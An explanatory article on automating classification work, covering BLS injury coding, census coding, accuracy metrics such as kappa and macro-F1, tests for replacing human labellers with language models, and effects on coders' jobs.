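# Replacing Human Classification Work with AI: Accuracy, Speed and Effects on Jobs

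## What classification work is and how machines do it

Classification work means sorting cases into a fixed list of categories. Insurance staff sort claims, moderators sort posts, and clerks at statistics agencies sort survey answers. Computers have done part of this work since at least the 1990 US census, and general text models such as ChatGPT can now do much of it from written instructions.

In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Alexander Measure, who was an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives a typical case from the agency's count of workplace injuries. An employer reports that a "sanitation worker" mopping a gym floor slipped on the wet surface, fell and fractured an arm. A coder assigns the report five codes: 37-2011 for the occupation (janitor), 111 for the nature of the injury (fracture), 420 for the part of the body (arm), 422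 for the event (a fall from slipping) and 6620 for the source of the injury (the floor).

The occupation takes some thought, because "sanitation worker" could also describe someone who collects rubbish. The entry for 37-2011 in O*NET Code Connector, a lookup tool for US occupation codes, covers people who keep buildings clean, but "sanitation worker" is not among its ten sample job titles. The mopping determines the code, because BLS's *Classification principles* direct coders to classify jobs by the work performed. If a job fits two occupations, the coder picks the one that requires more skill or, if the skill is equal, the one that takes up more of the worker's time.

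The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes separate rules for coding injuries, called the *Coding Selection Rules*. If a worker sprains a finger and fractures a wrist, the coder records the fracture because it is more severe. If someone slips on ice in a parking lot and falls, the source is the parking lot and the ice is a "secondary source". If a box on a forklift hits a worker, the source is the forklift, unless the box fell off first, in which case the source is the box. A sensible person who had never seen these conventions would often choose differently.

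A *classification task* consists of assigning each case (a text, an image or a record) to one or more categories from a fixed list. The *codebook* is the set of written definitions and rules for deciding which category applies. *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (Measure, 2013) counts 840 occupation codes, 440 event codes and 1,400 source codes in BLS's lists. It estimates that a person needs about five minutes per case, which added up to more than 20,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of ten employees.

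### Counting mistakes

Testing how well a *classifier*, meaning any automatic system that assigns categories, identifies falls in injury reports requires *reference labels*, the labels treated as correct for the test. Suppose there are 1,000 injury reports, of which 100 have the reference label "fall".

| | Really a fall | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's code: fall | 80 | 10 | 90 |
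| Classifier's code: something else | 20 | 890 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 10 reports in the top row that are not falls are *false positives*. The 20 falls that received some other code are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category, here 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the classifier flagged, here 80 out of 100.

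Accuracy, the share of all reports classified correctly, is 97 percent in this table. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never used the code for falls would still score 90 percent, with a recall of zero. Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the work. In content moderation, a false positive takes down a harmless post, while a false negative leaves a threat online.

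### Rules written by hand

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if it "can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed rules". *Routine cognitive work* consists of routine tasks that handle information, such as record-keeping, calculation and the repetitive customer service of a bank teller. The paper classes medical diagnosis and legal writing as nonroutine. It also classes reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine because, although most adults do it easily, nobody could write the procedure down.

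Coding injuries looks routine by this definition because there is a codebook. The simplest kind of classifier is a codebook that a programmer has turned into hand-written rules. Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* gives the example of a rule that assigns code 37-2011 if the job title contains the word "janitor". If the word is absent, the program moves on to the next rule.

Keyword rules can miss many cases because employers use many different titles for the same job. BLS's 2011 survey contained 10,325 cases of injured janitors and cleaners, under more than 2,000 different job titles. In over 80 percent of the cases, the title included neither "janitor" nor "cleaner". A rule that looked for either word would have missed more than 8,000 of these workers, so its recall would have been below 20 percent, however high its precision.

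Adding more rules helps but takes a lot of work. For the 1990 census, the US Census Bureau had to sort some 22 million written answers into 232 industries and 504 occupations. It built a system from phrases in its clerks' manuals, with extra routines for misspellings, synonyms and special cases. Creecy and Masand (1992), in *Trading MIPS and Memory*, put the effort at 192 person-months, much of it spent getting experienced people to explain how they coded. In a test on answers from the 1980 census, the system would have cut the clerks' workload by 47 percent while making no more errors than they did. In the 1990 census, more than 500 clerks in Kansas City coded the answers it could not. By the economists' definition, this apparently clerical task was only about half routine in 1990.

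### Classifiers that learn from past cases

A *trained classifier* learns from thousands of cases that people have already labelled, so no one has to write the rules. Measure's 2013 slides explain the procedure with a toy example in which only the words "nurse", "assistant" and "mechanic" matter.

The program first turns each job title into numbers, 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. "Assistant mechanic" becomes 0 for nurse, 1 for assistant and 1 for mechanic. There are three possible codes, A, B and C, and each has its own weight for each word. The probability of code A is

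P(A) = exp(w1 × nurse + w2 × assistant + w3 × mechanic) / Z

and the formulas for B and C are the same with different weights. Z is the sum of the three exponentials, so the three probabilities add up to one. For "assistant mechanic" the slide gives 0.05 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.70 for C. (Exponentials of 1, 5 and 14 would produce exactly these figures, since they add up to 20.) The program assigns code C, or, if 0.70 falls short of a threshold that the agency has set, passes the case to a person.

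The computer learns the weights from past cases, adjusting them to make the codes that people assigned as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps the model from memorising oddities. Nobody enters the codebook's rules. BLS's occupation rules, for example, class helpers separately from the trade they help but class apprentices with the trade, and a trained classifier can learn this distinction only from how earlier coders treated such titles. If they were careless about it, the classifier will repeat their mistakes.

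Learning from cases also finds patterns that a person writing rules would be unlikely to think of. In the census data, Creecy and Masand found that 98 percent of answers containing "attorneys" belonged to the legal services industry, compared with 68 percent of those containing "attorney". Pairs of words also helped. Responses with "shop" in the industry answer belonged to general machinery 24 percent of the time, and those with "machinist" in the occupation answer did 29 percent of the time, but responses with both did 93 percent of the time.

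Their own system compared each new answer with all the previously coded ones and used the codes of the closest matches. It took four person-months to build, compared with 192 for the rule-based system, and would have cut the clerks' workload by 60 percent instead of 47. The comparison of building time slightly overstates its advantage because it excludes the work of coding the 132,247 stored answers. Clerks had coded each answer three times and experts had reviewed it, although the builders of the rule-based system needed the same answers for testing.

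BLS was in a similar position, having already paid for the human coding that its early classifier learned from. The classifier trained on 250,000 coded cases, which is around 20,000 hours of human work at five minutes each. It agreed with past codes about as often as the Bureau's own staff did.

Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, points out that a program that only counts words cannot distinguish "a man fell on a car" from "a car fell on a man", or interpret a misspelling like "lansaper" for landscaper if it was not in its training data. BLS therefore switched to neural networks, which can take word order into account, starting with survey year 2018. Since survey year 2021, it has used a language model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on injury cases.

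Past labels can also go out of date. For survey year 2023, the Bureau adopted a new edition of its injury codes and had to convert its old labels, some of which had no exact equivalent. According to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the share of codes the software assigned fell from about 92 percent to 81 percent.

### Language models with a codebook

A *large language model* is a general text model that can classify documents from written instructions, without training on the specific task. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes how political scientists can set one up to do this. The researcher writes a codebook with an entry for each category, giving the exact label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what does and does not belong, and perhaps some examples. A program then sends the model a single block of text containing a short instruction, the entire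 codebook, the document, and a reminder to answer with only a label. The program compares the beginning of the model's answer with the list of valid labels.

One of their codebooks covers political violence in Pakistan. It defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, but a clash between a crowd and the police counts as a "violent political demonstration". In the sample document, schoolboys demonstrating for the release of a detained student end up in scuffles and gunfire with the Rangers, a state force. Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, returned the right label but added an explanation, despite the instruction to return only the label.

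Here people write the instructions, which takes longer than one might expect. Even a seemingly clear word like "protest" needs a definition, because one well-known dataset of protests includes rallies in support of a person or policy and another excludes them. A model given only the word will make errors under at least one of these definitions. Halterman and Keith insist that writing the definitions "cannot be bypassed or automated". He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, describe a project on Chinese government documents in which three experts spent three months refining the codebook. In their own project, on transcripts of tutoring sessions, two experts met weekly for six months.

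He and colleagues also found a faster way to improve a codebook. They had six language models label 6,595 utterances with the earliest draft of the tutoring codebook and picked out cases on which the models strongly disagreed. Experts labelled some of these cases and explained their choices, and a language model used their explanations to rewrite the codebook. Models that used the new version matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 percent of the time, against 57.8 percent with the version that had taken six months. This is one project, and neither score is high, but the revision took only a few additional hours of the experts' time. Two methods that revised the instructions automatically, without expert input, did worse than the unrevised draft. These results support a weaker version of Halterman and Keith's claim, in which expert judgement is still necessary but much less of it may be enough.

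A model may not follow a codebook even when the codebook is good. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) separates errors caused by incomplete definitions from errors in applying them, which a researcher cannot tell apart from the final score alone. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow definitions by shuffling them among the labels, so that "rally" might be given the definition of another kind of event. On reports of US protests, Mistral-7B's answers matched the shuffled definitions 11 percent of the time and the labels' original meanings 56 percent of the time. Further training on human-coded examples raised its ordinary scores and made it stick to the original meanings even more.

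The test is harsh, since a human clerk given such a sheet might well suspect a misprint. Mistral-7B is also old and weak by the standards of late 2026. But the test shows that a model can score well on a familiar category without using the definition at all, which becomes a problem when an agency's definition differs from the usual one.

### Tasks, hours and jobs

*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. A job is a bundle of tasks, and classification can be nearly the whole bundle or a small part of it. Data labellers and injury coders do little besides classify. Claims examiners sort claims into categories, but they also chase missing documents and argue with claimants. Paralegals sort documents by relevance and draft other documents. Radiologists identify what they see in scans, perform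 procedures and advise other doctors. Economists usually measure an occupation's *exposure* to AI by counting how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up.

Automating a task, reducing the hours in a job and eliminating the job are therefore three different events. In survey year 2014, the first in which BLS used its classifier, the software assigned 26 percent of occupation codes and no other codes, according to BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). With five or six codes per case, that is about one code in twenty. The share of hours saved was probably smaller, because staff still had to read those reports to code the injury. Fully coding one report in twenty would have saved the reading time too.

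Even when hours fall, the job may survive. An employer can use the freed time for difficult cases, checking the software's output or work that nobody had time for before. It can also cut staff or stop replacing people who leave. The job disappears when the remaining tasks no longer fill a position or when the employer gives them to someone else. This can happen even if the machine can't do everything the worker did. Autor and colleagues observed that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, although they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

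A job's tasks often change while its name stays the same. Autor and colleagues estimate that computers explained 60 percent of the shift in US demand towards college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

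## How human and machine accuracy are compared

A classifier that agrees with a company's staff 80 percent of the time is performing poorly if two members of staff agree with each other 95 percent of the time, because it makes many choices that a colleague would not. If two members of staff agree only 70 percent of the time, the classifier may well be better at the job than they are.

Agreement with past labels also differs from accuracy when the labels contain mistakes. If staff chose the right category in 80 percent of past cases, a classifier that made no mistakes would agree with them 80 percent of the time, and one that copied every past label, mistakes included, would agree 100 percent of the time. BLS's first classifier matched past codes about as often as the Bureau's own staff did, but this didn't show which was wrong when the classifier and a past code differed.

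### Agreement and chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases to which two labellers give the same label. It can mislead when one category is rare. Suppose two moderators check the same 1,000 posts for threats and each flags 50. Both flag the same 10 posts, and each flags 40 that the other lets through. They agree on 920 posts, so their raw agreement is 92 percent, but each flagged only one in five of the posts the other flagged.

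Chance alone would produce most of the 92 percent. Two people who each flagged 5 percent of posts at random would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of them and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent, so they would agree on 90.5 percent without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the labellers got from there towards full agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

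For the two moderators, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each moderator had flagged half of the posts, chance would produce only 50 percent agreement, and the same 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to larger groups. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports it for several sets of human labels. People who answered yes-or-no questions about climate articles agreed 79 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. People who sorted pairs of words into 16 types of relationship agreed only 33 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.26. Their agreement was better than the percentage suggests, because with 16 categories they would have agreed by chance only about one time in ten.

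Kappa does not show who is right, because coders who learned the same mistake from the same supervisor will have a high kappa. Measuring accuracy requires reference labels that are more accurate than the work being tested.

### Rare categories

Accuracy has a similar weakness, as the earlier example of 1,000 injury reports showed. The *F1 score* for a category combines its precision and its recall:

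F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score that lies nearer to the lower of the two, so a classifier can't get a high score by flagging everything, or by flagging only the most obvious cases. The classifier in the example had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.80 for falls, which gives an F1 of 0.84, and its F1 for all other injuries was 0.98. *Macro-F1* is the plain average over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. In the example it is 0.91. A program that never used the code for falls would get 0 for falls and 0.95 for the rest, so its macro-F1 would be 0.47, despite an accuracy of 90 percent.

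Scoring each code separately matters for a list like BLS's 1,400 codes for the source of an injury. A few common codes largely determine the overall accuracy figure, but a safety researcher may want to count the injuries from one unusual machine. The drawback is that scores for individual codes are noisy. A test of 1,000 cases can't include all 1,400 codes, and if a code appears only once, its score depends on a single case.

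### The injury-coding test

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how BLS made reference labels for its injury survey. The survey collects about 300,000 descriptions a year, and each receives six codes, the five from the gym-floor example and one for the secondary source. BLS drew 1,000 cases at random from the 2011 survey, hid their original codes and sent each case to three coding experts in different regions. The experts coded the cases without consulting earlier cases or each other. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. They found two cases in which no occupation code was reliable, and Measure left these out of the occupation results.

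Measure used the remaining cases from 2011 to 2015, about 1.3 million, to build two classifiers. One was a set of logistic regression models, the word-weighing method BLS was already using. The other was a neural network that reads each word letter by letter and learns all six codes together. It trained on 1.2 million cases, and Measure used another 100,000 to decide when to stop training.

The accuracy of both classifiers was compared with that of the codes BLS had originally given the 1,000 cases in 2011. Trained coders had assigned those codes, software had checked them for inconsistencies, and state and national reviewers had gone over them. The "human" accuracy in the table is therefore that of the whole process, whereas nobody corrected the classifiers' answers. But this routine process handled hundreds of thousands of cases a year, so its accuracy does not show how well a good coder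 can do with plenty of time.

| Code | Human process, accuracy (%) | Logistic regression, accuracy (%) | Neural network, accuracy (%) | Human process, macro-F1 (%) | Neural network, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 56.0 |
| Nature | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 32.2 | 44.4 |
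| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 | 40.7 | 52.4 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | not built | 85.0 | 18.2 | 26.2 |

The neural network did better than the human process on every code and by both metrics. Measure reports 39 percent fewer errors, an average of six reductions ranging from 27 percent for the secondary source to 55 percent for the nature of the injury.

The last row shows why macro-F1 is useful. Most cases have no secondary source, so a coder who always left the field blank would usually be right. The human process was right 79.4 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 of 18.2 means it did badly on most individual codes.

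The human process got the event wrong in almost half of the cases, but many of these errors were between closely related codes. The first two digits of a code give the broad category. When Measure compared only those digits, the human process was right about the event 82.1 percent of the time and the neural network 86.7 percent, so the gap shrank from 17 points on the full code to under 5. Logistic regression, which had been 9 points ahead of the human process on the full code, fell slightly behind it, at 81.4 percent. Someone who needs only the broad categories therefore gains much less from the software.

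A classifier trained on human codes, mistakes included, can be more accurate than the people who assigned them, probably because those people made different mistakes. Oh gives inconsistent coding across regions as one of the Bureau's reasons for turning to computers. A classifier trained on more than a million cases learns the most common choice for each kind of description, so it picks up only the mistakes that most coders share. The most common choice can be right even when a third of coders choose wrongly.

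The experts also had difficulty with the work, and on average two of them gave the same code only 70.4 percent of the time. Measure gives the example of the job title "firefighter/paramedic". The occupation list has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, and the title doesn't show which one applies. No classifier can fix this, so BLS would have to ask employers for different information or change the codes.

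Measure does not report how the neural network compares with a single expert, but the 70.4 percent agreement rate between experts allows a guess. If that figure covers all the codes and two experts rarely make the same mistake, they agree mostly when both are right. Experts who are each right 84 percent of the time would then agree in about 71 percent of cases (0.84 × 0.84). The neural network's average accuracy over the six codes was 82 percent, so it was probably only about as good as one expert working carefully alone, though it clearly beat the Bureau's routine process.

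### Ten years of use

The classifiers coded every case in the test, but in actual use people assign a code when the software's confidence is below a threshold (a later section explains how an agency sets it). BLS started with the easiest cases, such as "RN" for registered nurse, and added codes over time. The table gives BLS's figures for the percentage of each code that the software assigned. The last column is the unweighted average of the six percentages.

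| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 | 42 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 59 | 74 | 0 | 68 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 | 85 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

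The automation rate has fallen twice. One drop came in 2020, when employers began reporting COVID-19 cases, which were not in the training data. BLS had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", and the average automation rate fell from 85 to 66 percent. BLS then added those hand-coded cases to the training data, and the software assigned about 92 percent of all codes for 2021 and 2022.

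The second fall came in 2023 with the new edition of the injury codes, when the rate for nature of injury dropped from 95 to 72 percent. Occupation codes come from a separate list, and their rate rose from 83 to 89 percent, which supports the Bureau's explanation that the converted labels caused the fall.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a 2025 filing for the government's approval of the survey, gives the newest rate, 84 percent for 2024. That figure may change because the 2024 survey was still under way. At a similar stage a year earlier, the bureau's *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gave 83 percent for 2023, and the final figure was 81 percent.

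The 2022 figures only set limits on the share of reports that needed no human coder, because a single missing code can be enough to require a reader. That share was at most 83 percent, since people assigned the occupation in the other 17 percent. It was at least 52 percent, since people would have had to read 48 percent of reports if no report was missing more than one code. Some human checking also continued. Measure's 2019 slides recommend holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the software, in case something unexpected happens.

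### What became of the coders

Before automation, reading and coding the reports took about 25,000 hours a year, plus time for checking, according to *The Future Has Begun*, a study of AI in US government by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. Employees worried about software taking over part of their job. The Bureau's commissioner and other leaders told them the software would help the agency achieve its mission, and the Bureau ran training sessions on what machine learning does. John Ruser, a former assistant commissioner, said coders could now concentrate on complicated cases and call employers to clarify their answers.

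Later accounts are similar. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said staff had more time to review the codes and to contact companies whose responses they needed. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the injury software as in use and says it lets staff focus on "complex or uncertain cases". It also lists software that recommends occupation codes for the Bureau's wage survey, and reports that this significantly reduces the time human coders need.

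These accounts all rely on managers, the software's developer or the department. None quotes a coder or gives the number of coders before and after, so they can't rule out that some positions disappeared as people left.

It is plausible that few positions were lost, because BLS's regional offices share the coding with state agencies, and 42 states and the District of Columbia planned to take part in the 2024 survey. Even if the state agencies had done all 25,000 hours of coding, each would have averaged fewer than 600 hours a year, less than a third of a full-time job. In many of these offices coding must have been one duty among several, and an office can lose a duty of that size without losing a position. The losses, if any, would have been spread across dozens of separate payrolls and hard to see.

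### Testing whether a model can replace a labeller

BLS used 3,000 expert codings and a second round of review. Many organisations can't afford that, and some tasks, such as judging whether a reply to an upset teenager is supportive, have no right answer that an expert could look up. For these situations, Calderon and colleagues propose the *alternative annotator test* ("annotator" means labeller), which checks whether a model matches the other labellers better than the person it would replace does. The test needs at least three people who label the same cases, and 50 to 100 cases are often enough.

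Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla label the same 100 injury reports as "fall" or "something else", and a model labels them too. The test first sets Ann aside. For each report, it scores the model by the share of the remaining people, Ben and Carla, who chose the same label, and scores Ann the same way. If Ben, Carla and the model all say "fall" and Ann says "something else", the model scores 1 and Ann scores 0. If Ben and Carla choose different labels, the model and Ann both score one half, so the report is a tie.

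The next step is to count how often each does at least as well as the other. Suppose the model scores higher than Ann on 15 of 100 reports, Ann scores higher on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good as Ann on 80 percent of reports, and Ann is at least as good as the model on 85 percent.

The model does not have to beat Ann outright. Because human labour costs more, the test deducts a margin, written ε, from the human's figure. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.2 for experts. If Ann is an expert, her 85 percent becomes 65, and the model's 80 is well above it. A paired t-test then checks whether this could be luck in the choice of reports:

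t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is Ann's figure minus the model's (0.05), s is the standard deviation of the per-report differences (0.59) and n is the number of reports. The result is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.059, or about −2.5. If the model were worse than Ann by the full margin of 0.2, a result this favourable to the model would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the model "wins" against Ann.

The test then repeats the procedure with Ben set aside, and again with Carla. Three comparisons give the model three chances to win by luck, so the test applies a statistical correction (the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure) that makes each win harder to get. The model's *winning rate* is the share of people it beats. If this is at least one half, the model passes, and the researcher may use it in place of human labellers.

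The outcome depends heavily on the margin. If Ann were a crowd worker, the margin would be 0.1, t would be about −0.8, and the model would lose on the same labels. The margin is largest for the most skilled people because they cost the most. This is reasonable for a researcher on a budget, but a model that passes can be somewhat worse than the expert and much cheaper. An employer for whom mistakes are expensive should choose a smaller margin or require a higher winning rate, which Calderon and colleagues suggest for high-stakes work.

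The results also show that a raw score means little by itself. When labelling word pairs with one of 16 possible relationships, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the majority's label 38 percent of the time and passed the test. Human labellers agreed with each other 33 percent of the time on that task. When comparing two conversations with chatbots, GPT-4o matched the majority 68 percent of the time, while human labellers agreed with each other 66 percent of the time, yet it did not beat any of the three experts. That task had only about 82 cases per expert, and the test is harder to pass with few cases, so failing it does not prove that a model is worse than people.

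A model can pass the alternative annotator test and still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score. If the majority is wrong, a model loses points for giving the correct label. A model that makes the same mistakes as three careless labellers would therefore pass. In the BLS test, by contrast, the national office could side with one regional expert against the other two.

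The original test also requires the same people to label a shared set of cases, which is a practical problem because crowd workers often label a few items and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by all three creators of the original test, found that 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet the original's requirements. The new version ignores who gave which label. A computer draws cases at random, draws three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that still works when different people label different cases. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again.

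The computer repeats this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the draws, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10 percent. If the people have an alpha of 0.6, the group that includes the model must stay above 0.56, and if they have an alpha of 0.9, it must stay above 0.89. The allowed increase depends on how much people disagree, whereas in the original test it depended on how much they cost. This seems the better rule for an employer who cares mainly about quality, since it allows little additional disagreement on tasks where people are consistent.

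Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on text, images, audio and video. Of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 71 passed with instructions to reason step by step, and 95 passed when each model used whichever of five kinds of instructions suited it best. They advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2, which would rule out the two moderators with a kappa of 0.16. They also warn that a model can pass overall while disagreeing with a smaller group of labellers. If the purpose is to represent different groups' views of, say, what counts as offensive, they suggest running the test separately for each group.

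## Language models against crowd workers and trained coders

Most comparisons of language models with human labellers come from social scientists, who sort large numbers of tweets, speeches and news articles into categories. They used to hire trained students or *crowd workers* to do this. Crowd workers are paid per item through an online platform, and they cost less than trained students but make more mistakes. Published results for models range from near-perfect agreement with the reference labels to little better than chance. Much of this variation comes from how researchers chose the texts and the reference labels.

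### Early wins over crowd workers and experts

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared how well ChatGPT and crowd workers labeled four datasets for relevance, topic, stance and framing (for instance, whether a tweet presents content moderation as a problem). ChatGPT did better than the crowd workers at about one-thirtieth of the cost per item, according to Haman (2026) in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders*.

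The reference labels favoured clear texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reused the data, which included two people's labels for each text, in *Large Language Model Hacking*. Like Gilardi and colleagues, they dropped the texts on which the labellers disagreed. This kind of test compares performance only on texts that two careful readers interpret the same way.

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, tweets by members of parliament in 11 countries and asked it to identify which of the country's two largest parties the author belonged to. Party membership is a matter of public record, so the study did not need human reference labels. GPT-4 classified 467 of the 500 US tweets correctly (93.4 percent), beating both crowd workers and human experts.

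Unlike most office classification, this task had no codebook. Törnberg instructed GPT-4 to use its knowledge of the country's politics and make its best guess. Some tweets depended on facts such as Swedish parties' views on the size of the wolf population, which a model trained on a large part of the internet is more likely to know than a crowd worker is. Törnberg also describes a significant share of the tweets as nearly impossible to guess, such as birthday wishes to staff. A score of 93 percent on such material raises the suspicion that GPT-4 had seen some of the tweets, with their authors' names, in training. Törnberg ran a similar analysis on randomly selected users, whose party is not public, to check that the model did about as well on them.

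*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from published studies. It used 11 password-protected datasets to reduce the risk that GPT-4 had seen the data in training. GPT-4's labels were generally good, but their quality varied a lot from task to task, even within one dataset.

### Near-perfect scores on clear cases

Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, shows how much cheap models have improved since then. In September 2025 he gave 59 low-cost models 1,000 short posts about academic research to sort into five categories: sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral question and procedural statement. The ten best models agreed with the reference labels 97.2 to 99.8 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, scored 79.6 percent on the half of the posts he had divided evenly among the five categories.

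The instructions and one post come to about 295 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so classifying 50,000 posts takes about 15 million tokens. For the ten best models, the cost came to between $1.18 and $5.10.

No human coders took the test, so these scores do not show that the models match them. The reference labels came from three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. A post entered the benchmark only if all three gave it the same label. Haman then checked all 1,000 labels without a second coder.

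The posts were also synthetic. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one to fit a category, with instructions that it make a single point and be easy for a person to interpret but difficult for a standard classifier. This filtered out ambiguous posts, as did the requirement that the three judges agree. The first filter probably mattered more, since the judges agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for the evenly spread half. Real posts aren't written to fit a category, and many would fit two of the five or none.

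ContentBench is more informative about sarcasm, which most classifiers used to get wrong. The other half of the benchmark is 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had mislabelled. Most of the top ten models recognised the sarcasm in at least 98 percent of them. Weaker models still failed, including Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It agreed with 76 percent of the labels in the evenly spread half but only 4 percent in the sarcastic half.

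### Low agreement with published labels

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu got much less favourable results in 2025, when they had 15 models relabel the texts from 14 published political science studies for *Data annotation with large language models*. Yang (2025), summarising the paper on Bluesky, described the models' agreement with the original labels as "pretty low" and their agreement with each other as only moderate. *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, a reader's published notes on the paper, gives Krippendorff's alpha as 0.12 to 0.41 between models and the original labels and 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models, against a recommended minimum of 0.8.

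These figures understate the models' accuracy for two reasons. In many of the datasets nearly all texts fall into one category, so a model can match most of the labels and still get a low alpha, as with the two moderators whose kappa was 0.16. The original labels, some from human coders and others from older trained classifiers, also contain errors, so a model that classifies a speech correctly is marked wrong if the older classifier misclassified it.

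We can judge an alpha of 0.4 only if we know how well people would have done on the same texts with the same instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 studies they chose themselves. They took 100 texts from each study and asked one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy or used moral rhetoric. The three, all PhD students in political science, labelled every text without discussing any. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts with the same codebooks.

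| | Seven studies where the coders agreed more | Seven studies where they agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with each other (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders, without Mistral-7B (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one coder when the other two agree (%) | 89 | 81 |
| Models match one coder when the other two disagree (%) | 66 | 65 |

All the models except Mistral-7B agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In half of the studies, the people agreed so little with each other that their alpha would have fallen in the middle of the range Yang and his co-authors found for models. On whether a passage used emotive rhetoric, the three coders agreed no better than chance.

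The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the studies and gave them the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which the models agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other on 93 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, so even people who knew the subject often disagreed on the difficult texts. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found a similar pattern across four datasets and three models. The amount of disagreement among human labellers predicted a model's agreement with them better than the labellers' demographic group did.

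Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowd workers 20 texts each. In both groups of studies, the workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did. They often disagreed with each other even on texts that everyone else found easy, which suggests the cause was inattention rather than ambiguous texts.

This is good evidence that recent models can replace crowd workers on such tasks, but weaker evidence about trained coders. The three PhD students had no training on the individual tasks, no trial round and no meetings to settle differences, all of which a professional coding team would normally have. Nakamura and colleagues accept that their benchmark probably understates what such a team would achieve. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the codebooks from the published articles, which may have led to wording that suits language models.

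### Codebooks, models, languages and missing information

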